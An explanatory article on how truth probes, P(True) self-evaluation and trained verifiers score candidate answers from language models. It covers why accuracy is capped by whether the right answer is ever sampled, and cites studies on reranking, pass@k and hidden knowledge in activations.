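# When truth probes can only judge answers the model itself proposes

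## What do truth probes and self-evaluation score, and who supplies the answers?

A truth probe is a small classifier that predicts from a language model's internal activations whether a statement or an answer is correct. Researchers build these probes because language models state false answers as fluently as true ones, so the wording reveals little about whether an answer is correct. In self-evaluation, someone shows the model a proposed answer and asks whether it is correct, which requires no access to the activations. A verifier is a model trained or prompted to judge answers, often those of a different model. All three methods are scorers, meaning that they take a question and a candidate answer and return a number for how likely the candidate is to be correct.

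A scorer doesn't generate the answers it compares. In most practical uses, the same language model supplies the candidate set, which is all the answers the scorer compares for one question. An answer the model almost never produces will therefore almost never get a score, however good that score would have been.

### How a language model produces an answer

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every token, meaning a word or piece of a word, that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), illustrates this with a vocabulary cut down to four words. After "So long and thanks for", the example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A decoding procedure picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text until it reaches a stopping point.

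Since every step has a probability, a whole answer has one too. For a question q and an answer a made of n tokens, it is the product of the steps:

P(a|q) = P(a₁|q) × P(a₂|q, a₁) × … × P(aₙ|q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

The model thus defines a probability distribution over all possible answers, including many it will in practice never give. Anyone with access to the token probabilities can compute P(a|q) for any answer they choose by feeding in the question followed by that answer and reading off the probability of each token in the answer.

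Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so the same question always yields the same single answer. The survey *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) explains that this answer may not be the most probable one overall, because the most probable token at one step can lead to improbable continuations.

Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability. In the four-word example, "the" would come up about one time in three. Repeated sampling gives varied answers to one question, so it is useful for filling a candidate set.

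A setting called temperature controls how varied the samples are. The model computes a raw score, or logit, for each token, and the decoder divides the logits by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" to 0.59 and cuts that of "that" to 0.02, while a temperature of 0.1 raises "all" to 0.95, close to greedy decoding. At a temperature of 10, the probabilities of the four words lie between 0.23 and 0.27. High temperatures make rare answers appear more often, but they make all improbable tokens more likely, and most of those are improbable because they are wrong or make no sense.

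### Four formulas and a trained judge

The simplest scorer is the likelihood itself, S(q, a) = P(a|q). It has an obvious defect, which is that each further token multiplies the product by a number below one, so long answers score worse than short ones for no reason to do with truth. The usual repair is to normalise for length by taking the n-th root:

S(q, a) = P(a|q)^(1/n)

This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

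P(True) comes from Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study at the AI company Anthropic. Their prompt gives the question and a proposed answer, then asks whether the proposed answer is (A) True or (B) False. The score is the probability that the model assigns to the "True" option:

S(q, a) = P("True" | q, a)

In a variant, the prompt also lists five of the model's own samples as "brainstormed ideas" before the question about one of them. Either way, the score applies to a specific answer already in the prompt.

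A linear probe uses the hidden state, a long vector of numbers that the network computes at each layer and each token on the way to its output. Call this vector h(q, a) when the model has just processed the question and the answer. The probe is a logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of the vector's entries and squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

S(q, a) = σ(w · h(q, a) + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

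Training on answers labeled correct or incorrect sets the weights w and the constant b and leaves the language model unchanged. The choice of layer and token matters a lot. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that probes on several 7- and 8-billion-parameter models worked best at the tokens that carry the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut.

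A trained verifier is usually a whole language model, so no short formula describes it. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) built an early and influential one at OpenAI in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They fine-tuned a model, the generator, on grade-school maths problems and sampled 100 solutions from it for each training problem. They labelled each solution by whether its final number was right, then trained a second model to predict that label from the problem and the solution. Other verifiers need no special training. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) prompted ordinary models to reason about a solution and then output "correct" or "incorrect".

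Different scorers can give the same candidate answers very different scores. For example, *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) asked Google's open-weight model Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine that is also called B58.

| Candidate | Correct? | Likelihood | Length-normalised | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
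| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |

Likelihood ranks "BMW" far above the other answers. Normalising for length makes the ranking slightly worse here because it moves the two-word "BMW Group" just above "Volvo". P(True) ties "Volvo Buses" with "BMW Group". Only the probe ranks both correct answers above all four wrong ones. Its top score is below 0.5, so a user who accepted only answers above that threshold would have rejected all six, but choosing among candidates depends only on their order.

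The researchers added "Volvo Buses" to this list by hand because it was the reference answer, the correct answer recorded in their dataset. The model did not produce it in 1,000 samples at temperature 1. This is a single question, picked as an illustration, so it cannot show how common such cases are.

Some related methods don't require a candidate answer. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to output P(IK), for "I know", the probability that the model will answer a given question correctly. Other researchers place a probe on the last token of the question, before any answer exists. These scores can help to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. They can't be used for within-question ranking, the ordering of rival answers to one question, because they are the same for every candidate.

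### Where the candidates come from

The commonest way to put a scorer to work is reranking, also known as best-of-N: sample N answers and return the one with the highest score. The idea is older than language models of the current kind. Welleck and colleagues trace it to parsing and speech recognition, where a cheap system drew up a list of hypotheses and a better one reordered it. In symbols, with a⁽¹⁾ to a⁽ᴺ⁾ as the samples,

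returned answer = the a⁽ⁱ⁾ with the highest S(q, a⁽ⁱ⁾), for i = 1, …, N

The maximum is taken over N sampled answers because, for most questions, nobody can score every possible answer. Gekhman and colleagues point out that a question about whom someone married has about 8.2 billion people as possible answers.

Cobbe and colleagues ranked 100 samples per test problem. They stopped fine-tuning the generator early, after two passes over the data, because further training made its solutions less diverse and the verifier depends on coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct. Orgad and colleagues used a probe to choose among 30 samples. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) still includes this approach among its baselines, using a separate reward model, a scorer trained to rate outputs, to pick the best of eight samples. Where a task permits an exact check, a program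 can judge the samples more reliably, though they still come from the model. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) mentions unit tests for code and proof checkers for mathematics.

Other set-ups use candidate answers that the model did not propose. To test P(True) on existing multiple-choice questions, Kadavath and colleagues took the correct option and one random wrong option for each question and had the model judge each separately. In a yes/no pair, the experimenter completes the same question once with "yes" and once with "no", which covers every possible answer. A verifier can also judge another model's answers. *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter verifier that was trained on answers from a model of its own size and then judged answers from a 32-billion-parameter model.

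| Who supplies the candidates | Common uses | Is a correct one sure to be there? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself, by sampling | Reranking, self-evaluation | No | Orgad and colleagues: 30 samples per question |
| A dataset | True/false statements, multiple choice, yes/no pairs | Usually, by design | Kadavath and colleagues: one right and one wrong option |
| A person | Checking a proposed answer, adding the reference answer | Only if the person knows it | Gekhman and colleagues: reference answer added by hand |
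| Another model | Judging a different model's solutions | No | Lu and colleagues: solvers and verifiers from different model families |

The scorers have the same form in every row. Kadavath and colleagues note that a language model generally has no explicit way to tell whether the tokens in its input are its own or someone else's. The rows still differ as tests. Kadavath and colleagues expected a model to find its own samples harder to judge than options written by people, since its samples tend to look plausible to it. And high accuracy on true/false statements is measured where someone has already written the true statement.

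The source of the answers also affects what a probe learns. Gekhman and colleagues describe two common ways to build training data, each with a possible flaw. The first pairs the reference answer with an invented wrong answer, which is often improbable text, so the probe may learn to detect improbable text instead of error. The second uses the model's own right and wrong answers. The right ones come mostly from familiar questions and the wrong ones from unfamiliar questions, so the probe may learn to recognise familiar questions instead. To avoid both problems, they kept only questions the model answered correctly with greedy decoding, and paired each correct answer with a wrong one sampled at a temperature of 2. They did not test whether either problem occurred in their setting.

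### A perfect scorer with nothing right to choose

Suppose someone asks a model which architect designed the public library in Ellerby, an invented town, and the correct answer is Ruth Calder. Across five samples, the model answers John Harland twice and Peter Moss, Edith Lowe and Thomas Reeve once each. The scorer attached to this model always ranks a correct answer above a wrong one. It would give Ruth Calder 0.97, but she is not among the sampled answers. It gives Harland 0.02, Moss 0.01, Lowe 0.04 and Reeve 0.01, so reranking returns Edith Lowe.

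The scorer made no mistake, since it put the candidates in a defensible order and gave them all very low scores. A rule that rejects anything under 0.5 would let the system decline to answer, which is better than naming the wrong architect, but the person who asked would still not learn that the architect was Ruth Calder. Drawing more samples from the model might help. If the model's probability of answering "Ruth Calder" is one in a thousand, five samples will include her name about one time in two hundred.

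A standard result about rejection sampling, in which a system draws answers until a verifier accepts one, has the same gap. Lu and colleagues show that with unlimited draws, the accuracy of the accepted answer approaches the verifier's precision, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct. Their derivation assumes that the solver has a non-zero probability of sampling a correct solution, but that probability could be as low as one in a million. In their own runs, the system stopped after ten attempts and kept the last answer if the verifier had accepted none.

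The five samples alone don't show whether the model knows who designed the library. Its parameters may hold nothing about the library, in which case the 0.97 is fictitious and no scorer could have found the architect. Or they may hold the fact in a form that a scorer can detect once given the name, even though the model almost never generates that name. The direct test is to give the scorer the name "Ruth Calder" and check the score. That requires someone who already knows the answer, and there may be no such person in the cases that motivate work on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people cannot check.

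## How much is lost when the right answer is never sampled?

In the Ellerby example, even a perfect scorer returned the wrong architect, because the right name was not among the samples. The same limit holds on average over any set of questions. For each question, let H be 1 if the candidate set contains a correct answer and 0 if it doesn't, and let Y be 1 if the returned answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. A method that only selects has to return a member of the set, so Y can be 1 only where H is 1. Averaging over all the questions gives

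accuracy ≤ coverage

Tomihari and Ichikawa (2026), in *LLM-as-an-Improver*, derive this ceiling and note that it doesn't require the samples to be independent. Nor does it depend on what the scorer reads, so it applies to a truth probe as much as to a vote. A better verifier can bring accuracy closer to the ceiling, but only new candidates can raise it. (Their own method has the model write new candidates from the verifier's comments.)

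### Never sampled, or sampled and passed over

The ceiling splits the total error into two parts:

1 − accuracy = (1 − coverage) + (coverage − accuracy)

The share of questions with no correct candidate is 1 − coverage, and the share where the scorer gave the top score to a wrong candidate even though a correct one was available is coverage − accuracy. More sampling can shrink only the first share, and a better scorer can shrink only the second.

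Several studies report both figures, so the subtraction is easy. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) drew 10,000 solutions per problem from Meta's Llama 3 models and tried choosing among them by majority voting, with a reward model, and with a combination of the two. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) introduced Weaver, which combines the scores of 33 reward models and prompted judges. *HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) trained a small network to score solutions from the generator's hidden states, so its method closely resembles a truth probe.

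| Source | Generator and test | Samples | Coverage | Accuracy | Never sampled | Passed over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MATH | 100 | 82.9% | 40.5% | 17.1% | 42.4% |
| Brown and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MATH | 10,000 | 98.4% | 41.4% | 1.6% | 57.0% |
| Li and Zhu | Llama-3.2-1B, MATH-500 | 8 | 61.4% | 30.1% | 38.6% | 31.3% |
| Li and Zhu | Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 8 | 87.1% | 56.8% | 12.9% | 30.3% |
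| Saad-Falcon and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B, four-test average | 100 | 91.9% | 87.7% | 8.1% | 4.2% |
| Saad-Falcon and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B, GPQA Diamond | 100 | 81.0% | 72.1% | 19.0% | 8.9% |

MATH is a set of competition problems, and MATH-500 is a selection of 500 of them. The accuracies for Brown and colleagues come from whichever of their selection methods gained most from the extra samples.

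Most of the error with the weaker scorers usually comes from correct solutions that the scorer passed over. With Weaver, about two thirds of the remaining error comes from questions where no sample was right. That share should grow as scorers improve, because better scoring can't fix those questions.

The most striking row for rarely given answers is GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options each. Someone guessing at random would almost certainly pick the right option at least once in 100 tries, yet on 19% of the questions the model never did. On those questions, the model was strongly biased toward wrong options rather than guessing at random.

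Coverage on maths problems could overstate a model's ability, because graders usually check only the final number, which a model might reach by luck. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions with correct final answers to grade-school problems and judged over 90% of them sound. Of the 15 solutions they read for problems that the model solved at most 10% of the time, 11 were sound, one was flawed and three belonged to a problem whose reference answer was wrong. These results are reassuring, but the check was small and used easy problems, so it can't rule out lucky answers on the MATH problems that models solve least often.

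### How many samples a rare answer takes

Let p be the probability that a single sample is correct for a given question, prompt and temperature. If the samples are independent, all k of them miss with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a probability p = 1% of giving the right answer on each try, the chance that at least one of 100 samples is correct is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. A set of 100 contains one correct sample on average, but some sets contain two or three and more than a third contain none. Raising the chance to 95% takes roughly 3/p samples.

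| p | Chance of a correct sample in 100 | Chance in 1,000 | Samples needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | about 30,000 |

In practice researchers don't know p. They draw N samples, count the C correct ones and ask what share of all possible sets of k samples would include at least one of those. Brown and colleagues use this estimator, which avoids the bias of plugging C/N into the formula:

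pass@k ≈ 1 − (number of ways to choose k from the N − C wrong samples) / (number of ways to choose k from all N)

For example, if one sample in 100 is correct, a random set of ten includes it 10% of the time.

The formula applies to one question at a time, and using an average p across questions gives badly wrong results. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reanalysed the Llama-3-8B-Instruct samples on 128 MATH problems. On average, the model solved a problem on 27% of tries. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would produce at least one right answer for 96% of them. The measured rates for each problem gave 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128.

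*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) derives how such a mixture affects the coverage curve. On each problem, the chance of complete failure shrinks exponentially with k, which the paper confirms on MATH problems. Averaged over problems, it can shrink far more slowly. If the density of problems near p = 0 behaves like p raised to the power b − 1, the share of problems still uncovered falls like k⁻ᵇ. With b = 0.5, a hundred times as many samples would cut the uncovered share only tenfold. After the first few dozen samples, nearly all the remaining progress must come from questions where the right answer is rare, so each further gain of the same size takes more samples than the last.

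Even so, repeated sampling can help a lot where a program can check the answers. Brown and colleagues raised the share of competitive programming problems that Google's small Gemma-2B model solved at least once from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000. On real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. But the eight older open models in the Pythia family solved none of the programming problems with 10,000 samples each. Brown and colleagues suspect that these models had seen too little code in training. More sampling could not have shown whether they were right, because a run of failures is consistent with both a very small p and p = 0.

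### What a thousand misses prove

Suppose that none of n samples is correct. The largest p that would still produce such a run at least 5% of the time satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so with 95% confidence

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the right answer is missing from 1,000 samples, its probability per sample, p, is below about 0.3%. If it is missing from 128 samples, a more common number, p is only below about 2.3%. An answer the model gives once in a hundred tries would be absent from 128 samples more than a quarter of the time, and one it gives once in a thousand would be absent from 1,000 samples 37% of the time. "The model never gives this answer" therefore means only that p is below a bound that depends on the number of samples, n.

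The bound also doesn't cover every question at once. If a dataset includes 1,000 questions with p = 0.3%, about 50 will have no hits in 1,000 samples each. A researcher who collects the questions with no hits will pick up those 50 along with questions where p is much smaller. Schaeffer and colleagues describe this as a limit on resolution, since n samples can't distinguish between rates from zero to 1/n. Any estimate of how those rates are distributed therefore has to assume a shape for the distribution.

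When the token probabilities are available, a more direct check is to compute the likelihood of the reference answer. This covers only one wording, whereas p adds up the probabilities of every wording a grader would accept. In the bus question from the previous section, the model never produced "Volvo Buses", but the shorter "Volvo" also counted as correct, and with a likelihood of 0.012 it would appear in about 70% of sets of 100 samples.

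The samples can also be used to estimate the total probability of the answers that haven't appeared, which is called the missing mass. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) describes the Good–Turing estimate, which is the share of the sample made up of answers seen exactly once. Three of the five samples for the Ellerby library were names that came up only once, so the estimated chance that the next sample is a new name is 60%.

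The fraction of draws whose answer appears exactly once estimates the missing mass, which is the total probability of the answers never drawn. In n + 1 draws, an answer with probability p appears exactly once with probability (n + 1) × p(1 − p)ⁿ. Dividing by n + 1 leaves p(1 − p)ⁿ, the answer's probability multiplied by the chance that n draws all miss it. This is the answer's average contribution to the missing mass after n draws. Summing over all answers shows that the expected fraction in n + 1 draws exactly equals the expected missing mass after n draws, an identity that *Forking* (2026) states for the continuations of a text. For any one set of n draws the estimate is noisy, with an error of order 1/√n according to *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024). It is barely more than a guess with five draws, and the error is still on the order of three percentage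 points with 1,000.

The missing mass estimate does not depend on which answers are correct. The missing 60% could include Ruth Calder, or it could consist entirely of other invented architects and misspellings of Harland. A large missing mass is often a bad sign, since a model with no information about a question may produce many different guesses. The estimate gives a rough upper limit, but no lower limit, on the probability of any single unseen answer, right or wrong. If the missing mass is 2%, no such answer can have a probability above 2%.

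An estimate of unseen knowledge, rather than unseen text, has to exclude wrong answers. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, asked models 30,000 times for lists of 20 mathematical theorems and kept only the names they could find in Wikipedia or two mathematical databases. They then used a smoothed Good–Turing estimate to predict how many more would appear in a hundred times as many answers. ChatGPT-4o had named 702 valid theorems, and they predicted a total of 1,189. Across the nine models and four kinds of list, the share of the predicted total already named ranged from 19% to 100%.

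That approach suits open-ended lists, where hundreds of correct items provide counts to extrapolate from. When a question has only one right answer, filtering out the wrong ones leaves no counts until the right one has appeared. The method also misses facts that a scorer could recognise but the model would practically never state, because it counts only what the model would eventually say if asked often enough.

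### Why more samples can lead to a worse choice

A developer with an exact checker and enough money can keep sampling to look for the right answer. If the scorer is imperfect, though, each extra wrong candidate is another chance for a wrong answer to score too high.

Suppose that the scores of wrong answers follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the right answer's score follows the same curve moved up by two. Against one wrong answer, the right one wins 92% of the time. Against m wrong answers it has to beat the highest of them, which happens with probability

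∫ φ(x − 2) Φ(x)ᵐ dx

where φ is the normal density and Φ(x) is the chance that a wrong answer scores below x. Working this out numerically gives 66% for 10 wrong answers, 32% for 100 and 12% for 1,000. A scorer that looks very good in pairwise tests would thus usually miss a single right answer among a thousand wrong ones.

This calculation fixes the number of right answers at one while the number of wrong answers grows, which roughly describes an answer the model gives once in a thousand tries. If the model keeps producing right answers at a steady rate, their best score rises too. With these curves, accuracy would then keep rising, because a higher score is more likely to belong to a right answer. Iyengar proves that, in general, as the number of samples grows, the accuracy of picking the top-scoring answer converges to the share of right answers among the very highest scores.

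The damage depends on whether a few wrong answers outscore all the right ones. Imagine a problem where 30% of samples are right, 69.3% are wrong with low scores, and 0.7% are wrong but outscore every right answer. Accuracy is 30% with one sample. Picking the highest-scoring of ten raises it to 91%, since the ten probably include a right answer and none of the high-scoring wrong ones. Accuracy falls to 50% with 100 samples and to 6% with 400.

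Cobbe and colleagues saw a milder version of this in 2021. The accuracy of their 6-billion-parameter verifier rose as it chose among more solutions per problem, up to about 400, and then began to fall. They attributed the fall to wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. They also found that a large generator with a small verifier did considerably better than a small generator with a large verifier. A larger generator raises coverage and makes right answers more common in the set, so both parts of the error shrink.

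#### Accepting or rejecting

Some scorers only accept or reject, as unit tests do for code. With enough samples, the accuracy of the accepted answer approaches the scorer's precision, as the previous section explained, and for rare answers that can be very low. Iyengar gives an exact formula for a system that picks at random among the accepted candidates. If the scorer accepts right answers at rate t and wrong ones at rate f, then with N samples

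success = [tp / (tp + f(1 − p))] × [1 − (1 − tp − f(1 − p))ᴺ]

The left-hand bracket is the precision, and the right-hand one is the chance that the scorer accepts anything. If a scorer accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones, about half of the accepted answers are right when p is 1%, about 9% when p is 0.1%, and about 1% when p is 0.01%. For nine in ten accepted answers to be right at p = 0.1%, the scorer could accept only about one in 9,000 wrong answers. With unlimited sampling, the model would eventually produce the rare right answer, but the scorer would accept far more wrong answers than right ones.

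Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how often wrong programs pass a verifier on short programming tasks. They used the ordinary unit tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests as the truth. Programs that passed the ordinary tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models, so often that several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. The rate of false positives also rose with the number of attempts, because the models solved easy tasks within a few tries and the later attempts went to hard tasks, where a passing program was more likely to be wrong.

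Stroebl and colleagues then added a penalty for shipping a wrong program. When the penalty was four times the value of a right program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models shown, even if computing was free. But false positives rose much more gradually for the Code Llama family, and many more attempts were worthwhile when the penalty was low. They could not explain the difference.

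Iyengar's later analysis found that the share of wrong programs that passed the ordinary tests rose from 1.5% for the weak Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This can be consistent with the earlier finding. A strong model writes few wrong programs, so most of its programs that pass are right, but its wrong ones tend to have subtle faults that a short test suite misses. A test suite that was strict enough for an older model may therefore miss too many of its successor's mistakes.

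#### The winner's score is too high

Users may also want to know how much to trust the returned answer. A score is calibrated if, for instance, 80% of the answers that get 0.8 are correct. Calibration measured on single answers does not carry over to the highest-scoring answer chosen from many.

Suppose half of all questions are easy, with every sample right and scored high, and half are hard, with every sample wrong but 10% still scored high. Among single answers with a high score, 1/(1 + 0.1), or 91%, are right, so a calibrated scorer would label them 0.91. If the system instead returns the highest-scoring of 50 samples, the chance that a hard question gets at least one high score is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. The selected answer is therefore labeled 0.91 on nearly every question but is right on only half of them.

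The hard questions in this example are exactly those where the model never samples the right answer. More sampling doesn't improve accuracy on them, but it steadily raises the winning answer's score. So a rule like the one suggested for the Ellerby library, to decline when all scores are low, gives less protection as N grows.

This can happen even when the scores don't change. It comes from mixing questions of different difficulty, which also makes scorers look better at choosing answers than they are. On a benchmark of software bugs, Iyengar found that a verifier ranked a right attempt above a wrong one 79% of the time when the two could come from different tasks, but 75% of the time when they came from the same task. One remedy is to check calibration directly on the winning answers. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) does this by comparing the winning answer's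 confidence with how often that answer is correct.

### How far newer scorers have closed the gap

In 2024, the obvious bottleneck on maths problems was selecting the right answer from the samples. Brown and colleagues found that their selection methods stopped improving at around 100 samples, while coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, kept growing. An answer that appears once in 1,000 samples never wins a majority vote, so that method was almost bound to stop improving.

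Weaver, first released in 2025, closed much of that gap. It turns the scores of its 33 verifiers into votes, estimates each verifier's reliability mainly from how the verifiers agree with one another, and weights the votes accordingly. It also needs correct labels for about 1% of the questions. Averaged over the four tests, the first sample from Llama 3.3 70B was right 68.4% of the time. Majority voting over 100 samples reached 72.2%, the best-ranked single reward model 72.7%, and Weaver 87.7%.

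The gain doesn't seem to hold everywhere. Iyengar took the published Weaver scores for samples from a slightly older Llama model and returned the top-scoring candidate. This worked well on MATH-500, at 86–93%, but gave only about 43% on 646 GPQA questions, slightly worse than picking with a single judge call. The original GPQA Diamond result of 72.1% used different questions and a different generator, so the two figures don't contradict each other, but the gap is large enough that 72.1% shouldn't be taken as typical. Saad-Falcon and colleagues themselves report that on a harder set of contest problems, so few of the samples were right that Weaver had difficulty picking them out.

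The hidden-state scorer of Li and Zhu, published in August 2026, is more relevant to truth probes. It has only about 2 million parameters and reads the activations that the generator has already computed at the end of each reasoning step. Increasing the number of samples from 8 to 64 raised its accuracy by 0.0 to 1.2 percentage points across four sizes of the Qwen3 model and two sets of maths problems. Li and Zhu suggest that many of the candidate sets were already near their ceiling. Weak ranking is another likely reason for the small gains. In the same settings, a right solution outscored a wrong one to the same problem only 54–68% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and the 92% assumed in the normal-curve example above. On harder olympiad problems, coverage was far above the accuracy of every scorer Li and Zhu tried, including a reward model with 7 billion parameters.

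The scorer's training also matters for rarely given answers. It learned by comparing right and wrong solutions to the same problem, 64 samples at a time, so problems with no right solution among their samples contributed nothing. Its accuracy on ordinary candidate sets therefore gives little indication of how it would rate the right answer to such a problem if someone else supplied it.

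## Do models recognise answers they almost never give?

Gekhman and colleagues at the Technion and Google Research tested whether three open-weight models recognise answers they almost never give, using about 1,700 factual questions. For more than half of the questions, none of the model's 1,000 sampled answers was correct. When the researchers added the correct answer to those samples, their probe ranked it above every wrong answer on about one such question in eight.

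### Knowledge as ranking

The usual way to test whether a model knows a fact is to ask once and grade the reply. The result then depends on the decoding method, and one right reply doesn't show that the model would accept a different wording of the same answer. Gekhman and colleagues also needed a measure that works the same way for a model's outputs and for its activations. They therefore defined knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For a question q, let A be the set of correct answers, with each wording counted separately, and let W be the set of plausible wrong answers. For a scorer S,

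K = (number of pairs a ∈ A, w ∈ W with S(q, a) > S(q, w)) / (|A| × |W|)

K is the share of correct-incorrect answer pairs in which the scorer ranks the correct answer higher. A tie counts as a failure, and random ordering would average 0.5. A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if the scorer orders every pair correctly and 0 otherwise.

The bus question from the first section has two correct candidates, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Likelihood ranks "Volvo" (0.012) below "BMW" (0.761) but above the other three wrong answers, and "Volvo Buses" below all four, so K is 3/8. Normalising for length moves "BMW Group" (0.114) just above "Volvo" (0.110), and K drops to 2/8. With P(True), "Volvo Buses" (0.980) scores above three wrong answers and ties with "BMW Group", while "Volvo" (0.926) scores above only "BMW engines" and "Stellantis",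 so K is 5/8. The probe gives "Volvo Buses" 0.465, "Volvo" 0.080 and no wrong answer more than 0.065, so its K is 8/8 and it is the only one of the four scorers with a K* of 1. All four would have ranked the candidates the same way if there had been only "Volvo" and "BMW engines", which is why the measure needs a large candidate set.

Gekhman and colleagues call a scorer external if it uses only the model's output probabilities, and internal if it can also use the activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal scorer has a higher average K on them than every external scorer, by a statistically significant margin.

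K is calculated separately for each question, so a probe can't get a high K just by detecting which questions the model is unsure about. Detecting uncertainty could be enough to do well on the usual test for truth probes, which is sorting a mix of true and false statements.

### The questions, the samples and the judge

The questions come from EntityQuestions, a dataset that turns facts from the database Wikidata into questions with fixed templates. Gekhman and colleagues chose four of its 24 kinds of fact: who someone is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, and who wrote a book. All four usually have a single clear answer and are harder to guess than, for example, a capital city, since there are only about 200 capitals.

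The models were Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Each model answered each question once with greedy decoding and 1,000 times at a temperature of 1. New samples added very little by the end; for the author questions with Mistral, the last 200 raised the total probability of the answers seen so far by only 0.003. Taking the wrong candidates from the model's own samples makes the test harder than picking names at random, because most random names would be more obviously wrong than "BMW".

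The reference answer was missing from the samples for 64% of questions on average, and the researchers then added it by hand. For 56%, the samples included no correct answer in any wording. The difference comes from questions like the Volvo one, where the model gave a correct answer in different wording.

A language model from a different family, Qwen2.5 14B Instruct, judged whether each candidate matched the reference answer. Gekhman and colleagues checked 1,080 of its verdicts by hand and estimated its accuracy at over 99%. But wrong answers outnumbered right ones by about 60 to 1, so a judge could score highly by rejecting almost everything. The share of accepted answers that were correct is a more useful measure, and they estimated it at 91% for the manufacturer questions and 100% for the record labels. Exact text matching would have found only 19–40% of the correct answers.

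They used the likelihood, its length-normalised form and P(True) as external scorers. They also tried asking the models to state a probability in words, but this did poorly in early trials. The internal scorer was a linear probe trained on questions that shared no relevant facts with the test questions.

### How far the probe outranked the model's own probabilities

The probe had a higher average K than any external scorer in all 12 combinations of model and kind of fact. Its relative advantage over the best external scorer averaged 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama, or 40% overall. A relative advantage of 40% means that if the best external scorer put 50% of the pairs in the right order, the probe would get 70% right.

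P(True) was the best external scorer in every case. The probe's lead over it was small for Llama mostly because Llama's P(True) scores were good, as the probe's lead over the two likelihood scorers was considerably larger. Llama thus judges answers more reliably than it produces them (a generation-verification gap), and most of that gap is visible without access to its activations.

The comparison with likelihood is also somewhat unfair. The model sampled the wrong candidates, so they tend to have a high likelihood, whereas the reference answer was added even though the model didn't sample it. P(True) is the more meaningful baseline for the probe because it doesn't directly measure how likely the model is to produce an answer.

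Gekhman and colleagues call their results a lower bound on hidden knowledge because a better internal scorer might find more. But their definition of hidden knowledge compares the probe with every possible external scorer, and they tested only three. A better external scorer would shrink the gap between internal and external scorers, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than 40%.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) suggests that the gap can be very small. On a verification task with exact labels, the difference between a model's logits for "yes" and "no" ranked answers nearly as well as a probe did. The probe's advantage, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, fell from 0.076 in a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 0.008 in one with 8 billion. This doesn't refute the earlier finding, because how much a probe adds probably depends a lot on the task. Gekhman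 and colleagues calculated P(True) from the logits of "correct" and "incorrect" alone, which ranks candidates exactly as the difference between those logits would. Their probe therefore beat the same kind of scorer, but on questions about obscure facts.

### Adding the answer that never came up

Gekhman and colleagues tested whether a model could recognise an answer it almost never gives by calculating K* twice, first with only the sampled answers and then with the reference answer added. If none of the samples is correct, they set the first K* to 0 because there is no right answer to rank. Adding the reference answer can raise K* to 1 only if the scorer ranks that answer above every wrong one.

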